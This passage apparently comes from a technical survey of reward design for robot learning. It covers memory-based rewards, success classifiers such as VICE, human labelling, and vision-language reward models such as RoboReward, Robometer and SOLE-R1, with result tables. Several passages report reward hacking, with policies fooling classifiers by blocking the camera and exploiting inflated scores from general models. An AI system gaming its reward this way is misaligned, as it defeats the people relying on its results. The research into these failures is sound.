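People preferred ROOT's movements to those of other methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, a modest lead. Sadikoglu and colleagues also had vision-language models rate the results, but these ratings can be misleading. The models gave one competing method 3.94 out of 5 for a trot that scored 0% on a measure computed from the simulator's exact states.

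### Rewards that depend on the past

A robot's current motion shows whether it is trotting, but some requirements depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a robot stands at a door, with a sofa one step to the left and the kitchen one step to the right. Someone says, "Go to the kitchen, but pass the sofa first." The robot loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for reaching the kitchen, which ends the attempt, so going straight there earns 9 points.

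Adding a bonus of any size for being at the sofa cannot make exactly one detour the best choice. The robot returns from the sofa to where it started, so a reward that depends only on its position is the same for a second detour as for the first. A detour takes two extra steps, so a bonus of 5 raises the total from 9 to 12. A second detour raises it to 15, and the best behaviour is to go back and forth between the door and the sofa for as long as possible. With a bonus of 1, a detour lowers the total to 8, so the robot goes straight to the kitchen.

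Adding one bit of memory, m, solves the problem. It starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 when the robot passes the sofa, and reaching the kitchen earns 10 points only if m = 1. Going straight there now earns −1, one detour earns 7 and two detours earn 5. The policy also needs access to m, because the robot should turn left at the door when m = 0 and right when m = 1.

The state of the world afterwards sometimes shows whether a robot followed an instruction. If the instruction is "wash the mug before you put it away", a clean mug in the cupboard is fairly good evidence that the robot complied. But if the robot is told to go past a sofa, looking at the sofa afterwards won't show whether it did, because passing a sofa doesn't change it.

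Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, build a limited memory into the reward. They divide a task into subtasks and use two additional reward functions:

- r_H(o⁻, s, o) scores the choice of subtask o in state s when the previous subtask was o⁻.
- r_L(s, o, a) scores action a in state s while the robot is working on subtask o.

In one of their simulated tasks, a robot carries apples and eggs from a table to a sink. It should always deliver a different kind of item from the last one, which r_H can score because it takes the previous subtask into account. It should also keep away from a stool, but only when it is fetching or delivering an egg. r_L scores this preference, since the same step past the stool is acceptable when the robot is fetching or delivering an apple.

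GPT-4o wrote both functions from the instructions, without access to F. For comparison, it also wrote flat rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. The table shows what percentage of the policies that completed the basic task also fully met the requirement about the order of subtasks.

| Simulated task | Requirement | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue supplies | Deliver all of one type before the next | 12.5 | 76.9 |
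| Apples and eggs | Deliver a different item each time | 0 | 87.5 |
| Salad | Chop the ingredients in a set order | 10.0 | 92.9 |

A flat reward cannot express the requirement in the first two tasks, so its low scores there confirm the theory but reveal little about GPT-4o. The salad task is a fairer test because the state shows which ingredients the robot has already chopped, so GPT-4o could have written a suitable flat reward. Only one of its candidates worked. Naming the subtask directly is apparently much easier than recognising it from hundreds of state variables. People who watched videos of the salad robots gave those with hierarchical rewards 4.47 out of 5 for following the required order, and those with flat rewards 1.70.

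Engineers still supplied the list of subtasks and a reward for completing the basic task, so GPT-4o only had to add the speaker's preferences about how to do it. The memory is also short. If "pass the sofa" comes immediately before "go to the kitchen", o⁻ serves as the remembered bit. If the robot stops to pick up a cup in between, o⁻ no longer contains the sofa, and the state needs a separate record that the robot passed it. Reward machines, an older approach that Qian and colleagues mention, can keep such a record for as long as necessary. They represent the reward as a small automaton that changes state when specified events occur. For the sofa, the two states "not yet passed" and "passed" would be enough.

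## Whether a reward function needs hand-built perception

Most of the reward programs described so far read state variables, which a simulator supplies but a real robot has to measure. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) argue that having to measure them defeats much of the purpose of learning from pixels.

### The perception argument

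Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A programmed reward is a formula over physical quantities, such as the mug's position.
2. A camera supplies only pixels, and no pixel contains the mug's position.
3. Someone must therefore build a vision system that estimates the quantities, or add sensors that measure them.
4. End-to-end learning promised to make exactly this work unnecessary.
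5. So a programmed reward brings back the work that end-to-end learning should have removed.

Singh and colleagues also point out that a robot that depends on extra sensors can't practise in places that lack them, and that a hand-built vision system doesn't improve as the robot gains experience.

The first premise is a little too broad. A robot's joint sensors measure its own movements, so a program can penalise jerky motion without a camera. The sensors also give the mug's tilt while the gripper holds it firmly, since the mug then turns with the hand, but they can't locate the coaster.

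Singh and colleagues' examples of the extra equipment are thermal cameras for liquids, motion capture and computer vision systems for objects, and accelerometers for doors. In *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search* (2016), Yahya, Li and colleagues trained four robot arms to open doors using camera images and the arms' own sensors. The score came from a motion sensor on the far side of the door handle, whose target readings came from a demonstration in which a person guided the arm through the movement.

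Schenck and Fox (2016), in *Visual Closed-Loop Control for Pouring Liquids*, heated water so that a thermal camera could show which pixels contained it. They used those labels to train a network to find water in ordinary colour images, and a simple feedback controller then poured to within 38 millilitres of the target on average. The work did not use reinforcement learning, so it had no reward function, but it shows how much engineering it can take to measure a liquid.

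### Training in a simulator

The third premise does not apply in a simulator, which supplies every position directly. The finished policy can still work from images alone, because the robot needs the reward only during training.

Xue, He and colleagues (2025) used this approach to teach a humanoid to open doors in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*. The reward program used the state of the simulated handle and hinge to determine whether the robot was approaching the door, opening it or walking through, and scored each stage differently. A teacher policy learned from the simulator's exact state, and a student policy learned to imitate it from colour images. After further practice in simulation, the student opened real doors in 83% of attempts, compared with 80% for experts who steered the same robot remotely.

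Xue and colleagues didn't have to build a door tracker, but they did have to build the doors used in training. They generated five types with varying dimensions, handle positions and hinge resistance, and covered them in random textures under 5,233 lighting backgrounds. When they trained without varying the appearance, the success rate was between 5% and 20%, depending on door type. With full variation, it was between 81% and 86%.

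Other results also depend heavily on simulation quality. In *GS-Playground* (2026), a policy trained in a photorealistic simulator to pick up a cube succeeded in 18 of 20 real attempts, while policies from three other simulators failed in all 20. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a drawer-insertion policy that succeeded in 90% of simulated attempts when given the exact state. A copy that used images instead reached 84% in simulation but only 15% on the real robot.

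Copying a teacher has its own weakness, because the teacher may act on information missing from the student's images. In *One Phase Is Enough*, Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) removed the teacher and trained an image-based policy directly on the simulator's reward. Only the critic, a network that estimates future reward during training, saw the exact state. Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) introduced this division in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*. With the same amount of computing, the direct method succeeded in 77% of attempts to push a T-shaped block into place on a real robot, compared with 30% for the copied policy. For inserting a peg into a hole with 2 millimetres to spare, the success rates were 67% and 23%.

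A programmed reward can therefore produce a robot that works from pixels without anyone building a real-world tracker. But Singh and colleagues wanted robots to keep practicing in the real world, and a robot can't use that reward to improve in its owner's kitchen, where no simulator reports the mug's position. Some tasks also need more than positions, which, as *Physical AI* points out, are enough to compute a distance but not to judge whether something is clean.

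### Extra sensors during training

Yahya and colleagues relied on their motion sensor during training, but the trained policy didn't use its readings either. They tested the policy on a door with an unfamiliar handle, and all four robots opened it from most positions. When they moved one robot's camera by 4 or 5 centimetres, it succeeded in just over half its attempts.

In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015), Levine, Finn and colleagues often used no added sensors. For most tasks, such as hanging a coat hanger on a rack, they put the objects in one of several known positions before each practice attempt. The reward program therefore had the target's location, while the policy learned to find the target in the image and could later work with new positions.

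Both methods move the work to a practice area that someone has to prepare again for each new task. A pressure sensor under the mug's coaster could detect a heavy object, but it wouldn't detect coffee on the table, and a robot could set it off by pressing on the coaster with its gripper.

### A person who judges each attempt

A person can tell at a glance whether there is coffee on the table. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, relied on such judgments to improve a Physical Intelligence policy on real robots. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and the software turns the label into a reward:

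- −1 for every step before the last
- 0 for the last step if the attempt succeeded
- −C for the last step if it failed, where C is a large number

A successful attempt loses one point for each step it took, and any failure scores worse than a slow success. A second network learns to predict the total reward still to come from the camera images and the instruction. Its predictions show which actions improved the robot's prospects, and the policy learns to favour those actions.

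One task was making a double espresso. An attempt counted as a failure if the robot spilled the coffee, dropped the filter holder or took more than 200 seconds. The reward penalised spills even though no sensor measured them. On the hardest tasks, the whole method more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Some of this improvement came from people who took over and corrected the robot during practice, rather than from the labels.

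In 2019, Singh and colleagues dismissed labelling every attempt as impractical because the algorithms of the time needed too many attempts. That objection is weaker for a robot that starts with a fairly competent policy. But someone still has to judge every attempt, and a single label doesn't identify when the attempt went wrong.

### Success classifiers

Singh and colleagues wanted a reward that works without constant supervision. They used a success classifier, a network that estimates from an image how likely it is that the task is complete. In its basic form the method has three steps:

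1. A person arranges several successful outcomes and photographs them. These are the goal images.
2. The classifier learns to distinguish the goal images from images of unfinished or failed attempts.
3. The robot practises, and after each step it receives the reward

r = log p(success | image)

The logarithm rewards early progress. The natural logarithm of the probability is −4.6 at 1%, −2.3 at 10% and 0 at 100%, so a rise from 1% to 10% adds as much reward as a rise from 10% to 100%. This helps only if the probability rises gradually as the mug approaches the coaster, but neural networks tend to switch abruptly from "no" to "yes". Singh and colleagues therefore also trained the classifier on blends of goal and failure images, so that a blend of 70% goal image and 30% failure image, for example, was labeled 0.7. Blending helped considerably in two of their three simulated tasks and hurt slightly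 in the third.

The pictures also specify part of what an instruction leaves open. If every goal image shows the mug entirely within the coaster, the classifier has examples of what "on" should mean. But a picture of the result doesn't show how to grip the mug or what route to take. In the experiment, the robot pushed the mug across the table, which might have surprised someone who imagined it lifting the mug by the handle.

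### How a policy fools the classifier

A classifier is reliable only for images similar to its training images. Suppose all the failure images show the mug far from the coaster, with bare table in between. The classifier might learn to treat visible table as the sign of failure. The robot could then earn a high reward by using its arm to hide the gap from the camera, which would be a case of reward hacking. A complete set of failure images would prevent this, but nobody can foresee every odd position the robot will try.

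Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, collect the failure examples from the robot's own attempts. Their method, VICE, alternates between training the policy with the current classifier as its reward and training the classifier to distinguish the goal images from the states the policy has just visited. If the policy earned a high score by putting the arm in front of the camera, images of the arm there become negative examples and the score drops.

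As in Bahdanau and colleagues' grid world, some of these negative examples show finished jobs once the robot begins to succeed. Instead of discarding the highest-rated states, VICE builds the policy into the classifier:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

Here s is the state (an image) and a is the action. D is the estimated probability that the pair came from the success examples, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to the action, and f is the learned part that serves as the reward. When the policy's results match the examples, the best possible estimate is D = 1/2. Training then no longer pushes f down, even though the negative examples include many successes.

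In a simulated task where an arm pushed an object to a target, training with VICE left the object 0.09 units from the target on average. The average was 0.25 with a classifier trained once, before practice began, and 0.17 with a sparse reward that correctly marked every step as a success or failure. VICE roughly matched a hand-written reward based on distances, which Fu and colleagues note can't be computed without the object's position. However, VICE needed 10,000 success examples for this task, and Singh and colleagues say it takes millions of practice steps.

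### Active queries

To make the method practical on a real robot, Singh and colleagues had it learn repeatedly from stored experience, which reduces the practice it needs. They also had the user look at an image at regular intervals and say whether the task was complete.

Singh and colleagues asked the user about the image with the highest estimated probability of success since the last question. They found that the common machine-learning rule, asking about the example the classifier is least sure of, worked poorly. A policy gains nothing from a success that the classifier misses, but it will learn to reach failures that the classifier accepts, and those are among the highest-rated images. If the user confirms that the image shows success, it is added to the goal images. Otherwise nothing changes, because VICE already treats every state the robot visits as a negative example.

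Tests of the method used a real arm that received only an 84-by-84-pixel colour image. Each task started with 80 goal images. The last four columns show the percentage of successes in ten trials after training.

| Task | Questions | Practice | VICE with questions | Questions without VICE | VICE without questions | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
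| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Put a book in an empty shelf slot | 75 | 3 hours | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

The user labelled fewer than one in 200 of the images the robot saw. A classifier trained only once, before practice, failed every time, so the difficulty was keeping the reward accurate while the robot learned to maximise it.

For the cloth task, Singh and colleagues also tried a programmed reward based on the gripper's distance from its final position, which required no camera. The robot moved its gripper there in a straight line and left the cloth undraped, because the joint sensors measured only the arm. Classifiers had another advantage on the bookshelf task, where the shelf had several empty slots. With the classifier, the robot usually chose the nearest slot, whereas a reward based on similarity to one picture would have favoured a particular slot.

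Each task had only ten trials, and in simulation the incomplete versions varied a great deal between training runs, so the 60% scores and some of the zeros could easily have come out differently. The classifiers also share nothing between tasks, so the user has to start again when moving from the mug to the book.

### Rewards on real robots since 2024

Success classifiers have since become a standard source of reward for practice on real robots. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains one for each task on about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which take around five minutes to collect by steering the robot through the task. The classifier is usually more than 95% accurate. A person also demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times and, for most tasks, corrects the robot while it practises.

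Luo and colleagues' robots succeeded in all their test attempts after one to two and a half hours of practice on most tasks, and six on the slowest. The tasks included inserting memory cards, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt. Imitation learning with the same amount of human data succeeded in 50% of attempts on average. Another task was flipping an object in a pan, for which an earlier project had needed motion capture. Luo and colleagues used only camera images and the robot's own sensor readings, and succeeded far more often.

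A classifier with 95% accuracy may still not be accurate enough. If a failed attempt produces 100 images and the classifier wrongly accepts 5% of them, the robot gets five undeserved rewards. Luo and colleagues therefore collect more examples when they notice such errors. *PAKT* (2026) uses a separate classifier for each of its four precise assembly tasks and gives a reward only when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.85.

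*EvoHIL* (2026) points out that developers usually stop updating the classifier before practice begins, so a person's later confirmations expose its errors without correcting them. EvoHIL feeds these confirmations back into the classifier, much as Singh and colleagues did with the answers to their questions. It never uses the classifier's own guesses as examples of success, because doing so could reinforce a mistake.

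Classifiers are useful even when the robot practises in generated video. *WoVR+* (2026) describes training inside a world model that predicts what the cameras would show after each action. The model produces images rather than exact object positions, so a classifier for each task or stage checks the predicted images for success.

In some set-ups, a person still presses a key when the robot succeeds. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) replaced this key press with a learned reward on three real tasks, including picking up an apple. A general video reward model tested for comparison often failed to distinguish near-successes from successes, and the robot's success rate didn't improve reliably with it.

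### Where measurement is still useful

Programmed rewards remain the usual choice in simulation. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, conclude from their survey that rewards based on state variables are precise but practical mainly in simulators and places fitted with sensors.

Precise tasks don't necessarily require such measurements, since image classifiers now supply the reward for inserting memory cards and pegs. Measurement is more useful when the important quantity is hard to see. For example, a force sensor would show how hard a robot is pressing on someone's arm, which a camera may not. A kitchen scale is the obvious way to check whether a cup contains exactly 200 millilitres. Schenck and Fox rejected scales for controlling the pour because the reading lagged by a second or two, but that delay wouldn't matter for a reward given at the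 end.

Many systems combine the two. Luo and colleagues used classifiers that take only images as input, but for grasping tasks they also subtracted a small penalty each time the robot operated its gripper. Yahya and colleagues penalised fast joint movements and high motor torques. These penalties need no external perception system, because the robot already has the readings or issues the commands itself.

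Luo and colleagues handle safety outside the reward. In tasks with contact, a hand-designed controller limits commands before they reach the motors. This limit applies from the first random movement, whereas the robot can learn from a penalty for excessive force only after it has pushed too hard.

The perception argument therefore holds for programmed rewards that depend on real-world objects, but not for all rewards. A person can supply a reward by looking at the scene, and a network can learn one from pictures. The network is also a perception system, but no one has to design it to compute the mug's coordinates. Someone still has to collect the pictures, and if each task has its own classifier, a household robot would need new pictures for almost every instruction.

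## Reward models that watch video and read the instruction

A household robot would need far fewer pictures if one classifier could serve every task. AGILE, the 2018 method that Bahdanau and colleagues tested in their grid world of coloured blocks, does this on a small scale by giving the classifier the instruction as well as the image. The same image can then count as a success for one instruction and a failure for another. But AGILE's reward model learned only from examples made for that grid, so it would not work on a photograph of a mug.

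Later reward models start from networks that already connect images with language. They take camera images or video and an instruction, and return a score, so in principle they can score a new task given only a new instruction.

### Where the score comes from

The July 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues covers several ways to build such a model, apart from reward programs like Eureka's:

- **Similarity scores.** CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, turns an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers. The reward is how closely the lists match. This needs no robot data, but a picture of a mug beside a coaster may match "put the mug on the coaster" almost as well as a picture of the finished job.
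- **Time order.** In a successful demonstration, later frames are usually closer to the goal. Frame t of a video with T frames therefore gets the label t/T, and a network learns to predict it. The labels are free, but they also credit the robot for time it spends waiting or searching.
- **Comparisons.** A person or a model decides which of two images or attempts is better, and a network learns scores that agree with these choices. Comparing is easier than grading, but it gives only an order.
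- **Trained progress prediction.** Developers take a vision-language model and train it further to answer questions about progress, using any of the labels above or grades from people.

These scores can look alike but mean different things. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, sort 114 methods by what each one measures, such as whether the task is done, how far along it is, or which of two attempts is better. A model that measures one of these well can measure another poorly.

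Video helps because one image may not show how far a task has progressed. When a robot has to move several identical cups, picking up the second looks much like picking up the first. Video can also show that a robot passed the sofa on its way to the kitchen, if the model receives the relevant frames.

### False instructions and shortened videos

Most robot recordings show successes, and a reward model trained only on successes could do well in training by giving every video the highest score. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failure examples from successful recordings by either changing the instruction or cutting the video short.

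A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on a stove shows partial progress if the instruction is changed to "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot did move the pepper, but no progress if it is changed to "clean the pot on the stove". Language models wrote the false instructions, and a vision-language model rejected those that didn't fit the video or the grade. The researchers also used RoboArena, a collection of real policy rollouts that people had already graded.

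Each video has a grade from 1 to 5:

1. Nothing relevant to the task has changed.
2. There is a small but insufficient change towards the goal.
3. There is good progress, but the result violates a major requirement or several requirements.
4. The result is nearly right and misses one minor requirement.
5. The result meets every requirement.

The grades describe the state at the end of the video, so they have no obvious place for a grip or a route.

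Lee and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 45,072 graded examples. They then tested these and 20 other models on 2,831 episodes whose grades a person had checked. The measure was the mean absolute error,

MAE = (1/N) Σᵢ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

where rᵢ is the correct grade for episode i and r̂ᵢ is the model's grade. If all five grades were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The table gives the errors of some of the models, with RoboArena also shown separately.

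| Model | All episodes | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, without the extra training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The averages hide large differences between robots and scenes. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one source of videos and 1.366 on another.

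The false instructions and shortened videos account for much of RoboReward's lead. Training the 4B model without them raised its error from 0.845 to 1.450. But most of the test episodes were made by the same procedure as the training examples, so the model may partly have learned to recognise that kind of failure. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, removing the artificial ones from training made little difference (0.797 without them, 0.806 with them).

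### Accuracy and learning

A more accurate reward model is useful only if robots learn more from it. Lee and colleagues tested this by training policies on three tasks in Robomimic, a simulator for robot arms, with reward models of varying accuracy. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's final performance was 0.83, so accuracy accounted for about 69% of the variation in performance. But nearly all of these reward models had trained on videos from the same simulator, so the result does not show how well a score on mixed real videos predicts learning on an unfamiliar robot.

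The simulations also showed that policies learned much faster from a reward model that graded progress than from one that gave a yes-or-no judgment. A five-step scale worked about as well as a continuous one.

The test on a real arm compared rewards from RoboReward with rewards from a person, who gave 1 for success and 0 for failure. Every version started from the same trained policy and used DSRL, a method that leaves the policy's network unchanged and learns which starting noise leads to good movements. The table gives the success rate over 20 trials.

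| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the training) | 5 | 10 |
| Person | 75 | 90 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |

On the drawer task, RoboReward came within two trials of the person's result, but on the monkey task it fell five trials short. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's robotics model, had a somewhat larger error on the benchmark than RoboReward and worked much less well for training the robot. These results agree with the correlation found in simulation, but two tasks add little evidence for it.

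### Comparing whole attempts

Failed attempts are hard to grade because progress can rise and fall. If a robot lifts a mug, drops it and picks it up again, someone would have to label the progress in every frame. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this labeling by comparing attempts. Its reward model can learn from a failed attempt using only the fact that a successful attempt at the same task was better.

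Robometer has 4 billion parameters and trained on a collection of more than a million recordings of 21 types of robot and of people. Its pairs of videos come from three sources:

- **Different quality:** two attempts at the same instruction, one of which got further.
- **Different tasks:** two videos of different tasks, with the instruction for one of them. The other counts as worse and gets a progress label of 0, however skilful it is.
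- **Rewound video:** a successful recording and a version that runs partly backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

Training minimises the sum of three errors,

ℒ = ℒ_pref + ℒ_prog + ℒ_succ

The model is trained with three losses. The first is −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the better video of a pair. This loss is 0.11 when P is 90% and 2.3 when P is 10%. The second is the error in predicting progress, where the label at time t in a successful demonstration of length T is t/T. The third is the error in predicting whether the task is complete. Both videos in a pair have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue to quality.

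To see what each part contributed, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested the model on unfamiliar scenes with two measures. The first is the correlation between the score and elapsed time in successful videos. The second is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of attempts that the final score orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. Without ties, a τ of 0.64 would mean that 82% of pairs were ordered correctly.

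| Training | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first measure barely changed while the second doubled. A model whose output tracks elapsed time can therefore score very well on successful videos and still be poor at telling a good attempt from a bad one. RoboReward 4B had a τ of 0.50 in the same test.

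On a real arm, again with DSRL and with π0 as the starting policy, Robometer raised success on a simple task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. RoboReward 4B raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer reached 70%, while RoboReward stayed at 20%. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The comparison was somewhat unfair to RoboReward, which is meant to grade finished attempts but was also used here during them. People still had to put the objects back after each attempt.

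### The probability of one word

*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model with no robot training. An earlier method, GVL, shuffles the frames of a video and has a vision-language model write a completion percentage for each. This works fairly well with large commercial models and badly with open ones. Chen and colleagues suspected that the open models understood the video but were bad at writing numbers.

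TOPReward instead gives the model the video so far, along with a statement that it shows a robot completing the instruction, and prompts it to decide whether the statement is true. The reward is

rₜ = log p("True" | frames 1 to t, ℓ)

where p is the probability that the model's next word is "True". Nothing has to be written out, because the software reads this probability inside the model. Chen and colleagues also tried using the probability of the instruction itself, but this worked less well. They suspect that if the instruction is to peel an apple, the word "apple" becomes probable as soon as an apple is in view, whether or not anyone peels it.

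With Qwen3-VL 8B, TOPReward's correlation with time order was 0.94 on 497 successful videos, compared with 0.32 for GVL with the same model and 0.86 for Robometer. The reward also depends on the instruction. For a finished task, it averaged −1.68 (a probability of about 19%) with the correct instruction and −5.04 (about 0.6%) with an instruction from another task.

Chen and colleagues then used the score to improve imitation learning. In training, they gave more weight to demonstration steps that raised the score and less to steps that lowered it. Across six tasks, a real robot arm completed 68% of the subtasks, up from 48% with ordinary imitation. This method depends less on the reward model's accuracy than reinforcement learning does, because the robot still copied people and could not seek out behaviour that the reward model overrated.

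The developers of Robometer and TOPReward disagree about which is better. Chen and colleagues, who developed TOPReward, found that it matched videos with their instructions much more reliably than Robometer did. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, who developed Robometer, found that it was far better at matching, and that TOPReward reached a τ of only 0.13 when ranking attempts. TOPReward is sensitive to the wording and format of its prompt, which may explain some of the disagreement. In a later comparison by Liang, Lin and colleagues, who developed neither model, Robometer did better, and TOPReward picked the most complete of several attempts less often than a random choice would have.

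That comparison also included Large Reward Models (LRM), a 2026 system that can estimate which way a task is moving, how far it has got and whether it is complete. Liang, Lin and colleagues report that these estimates can contradict each other. LRM's progress score stayed the same at about three quarters of the moments when the task's state changed. Its comparison of neighbouring frames detected 75% of the setbacks but only 17% of the advances.

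### Reasoning at every step

In the real-robot tests of RoboReward and Robometer, the policy could already do the task some of the time. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tackles a harder problem, in which the robot starts with random movements and learns from the reward model alone, without demonstrations or an outside signal of success.

SOLE-R1 is a version of Qwen3-VL 8B. At each step it receives the instruction, the first frame, the most recent frames and its own previous score. It writes a short explanation of what has changed, whether the change helped and what remains to be done, and then gives a score between −100 and 100. The software limits and rescales this score and uses it as the reward.

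In the first stage of training, the model learned to reproduce 1.2 million explanations and scores for 41,000 robot videos, along with more general material about space and time. The score is only a few characters at the end of a long text, so this stage penalized wrong scores only slightly. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for scores close to the correct one.

The test had 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real arm, none of them in the training data. The policy received images from two cameras and readings from the robot's joints and gripper. It reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 as the reward, on 7 with GPT-5, and on 5 with Gemini. Robometer and RoboReward led to almost no success outside one simulator. Schroeder and colleagues count a task as solved at 50%, so many of the 24 were still far from reliable. Each of the six real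 tasks also had only one training run.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly failed by giving scores that were too high, and the policies found ways to earn those scores without doing the task. SOLE-R1's failures more often came with low scores that gave the robot too little to learn from. In a review of 100 attempts, the general models' most common error was reporting a success that the video contradicted. For example, they could mistake an object hidden from the camera for one the robot had lifted. This was the main error in 42% of GPT-5's failures and 38% of Gemini 3 Pro's, but only 9% of SOLE-R1's. SOLE-R1 more often missed brief events, such as a button going in.

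Without the explanations, the scores became flatter and noisier. When Schroeder and colleagues replaced the realistic failures in the training data with videos of successful attempts that ran backwards in places, policies earned undeserved rewards more easily.

### Simulator distances in the training labels

When SOLE-R1 scores a new task, it needs no object positions, contact sensors or purpose-built tracker. In that sense it gives Singh and colleagues what they wanted in 2019, a reward from pixels without a perception system for each task. But its simulated training videos have labels computed from exactly the kind of state variables that they hoped to avoid:

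yₜ = (1 − β) · d_grip + β · d_goal

vₜ = (y_max − yₜ) / (y_max − y_min)

d_grip is the distance between the gripper and the points where it should touch the object, and d_goal is the distance between the object and its destination. The weight β lies between 0 and 1, and the developers tuned it for each task. The second line converts the combined distance into progress from 0 to 1, using the largest and smallest combined distances in the video.

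The weight affects how much progress the model learns to assign to each stage of a task. Suppose the gripper starts 20 centimetres from the mug and the mug starts 50 centimetres from the coaster. With β = 0.5, y is 35 at the start, 25 when the gripper reaches the mug and 0 at the end, so reaching the mug counts as 29% of the task. With β = 0.2, the values are 26, 10 and 0, and reaching the mug counts as 62%. Choosing β is like choosing the terms of a hand-written reward. The developers chose it once for each training task, and the network applied the results to tasks that nobody had measured.

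The real videos had no such measurements, so SOLE-R1 learned from the time order of their frames. RoboReward's labels come from successful demonstrations, human grades and generated instructions, not from distances between objects. Simulator state is therefore a convenient but not essential source of labels for a pixel-based reward model.

### Newer general models

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and stronger general models have appeared since. In November 2026, Liang, Lin and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and others on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Annotators had marked when the robot completed or undid each part of a task, so the correct score falls if a robot knocks over something it has just put in place.

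The table gives three measures: the correlation with time in successful videos, Kendall's τ for ranking attempts at the same task, and F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model detects most setbacks with few false alarms. The general models received each video as a sequence of frames. Flora-Rewarder, another specialised reward model, has 27 billion parameters. The last row is a baseline that uses only elapsed time.

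| Model | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ | Setbacks (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.891 | 0.601 | 0.305 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| Robometer 4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.683 | 0.196 | 0.225 |
| TOPReward | 0.379 | 0.081 | 0.182 |
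| Clock only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |

The best general models now rank finished attempts better than the specialised ones. Someone who wants to choose the best of several recordings, or discard bad demonstrations, could reasonably use GPT-6.1 Sol instead of training a reward model. Scores given during an attempt are much less reliable. GPT-6.1 Sol caught only 24% of setbacks, though 74% of those it reported were real. When it compared two frames at a time, it caught 36%, but two thirds of its reports were false alarms.

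General models noticed dropped objects fairly often but had trouble noticing when a robot put an object in the wrong place. A drop looks like a failure in any task, but a careful placement on the wrong shelf looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction.

None of the models could indicate that the camera had missed the decisive moment. When no view showed the task, most models that compared pairs of frames still indicated progress. Extra cameras helped several models that had separate inputs for them.

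The videos were recorded in advance, and no robot learned from the scores. GPT-5 failed as a reward when policies had thousands of attempts to find its mistakes, and a fixed set of videos doesn't test for that. SOLE-R1 ranks attempts far worse than Robometer on these videos, yet robots learned far more from it in its own developers' experiments. One explanation is that a robot learning from scratch needs useful scores throughout an attempt, which a ranking of final scores doesn't measure. Another is that developers tend to choose tests that suit their own model. Either way, the correlation of 0.83 from Robomimic can't be a general rule for predicting how well robots will learn from a reward model.

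### What the score inherits from the instruction

Suppose that there is a blue mug and a white one on the table. One person wants the blue mug on the coaster, another wants the white one, and both say "put the mug on the coaster". A reward model computes

r = F(video, ℓ)

and both people have supplied the same ℓ. A video of the robot moving the white mug must therefore get the same score for both of them, although only one is satisfied. Sharper vision or longer reasoning can't change this while the video and the sentence are the model's only inputs. If the model accepts either mug, the policy will probably learn to take whichever is easier to reach. If the training videos happened to contain more blue mugs, the model may favour blue, and the policy would then learn a preference that nobody expressed.

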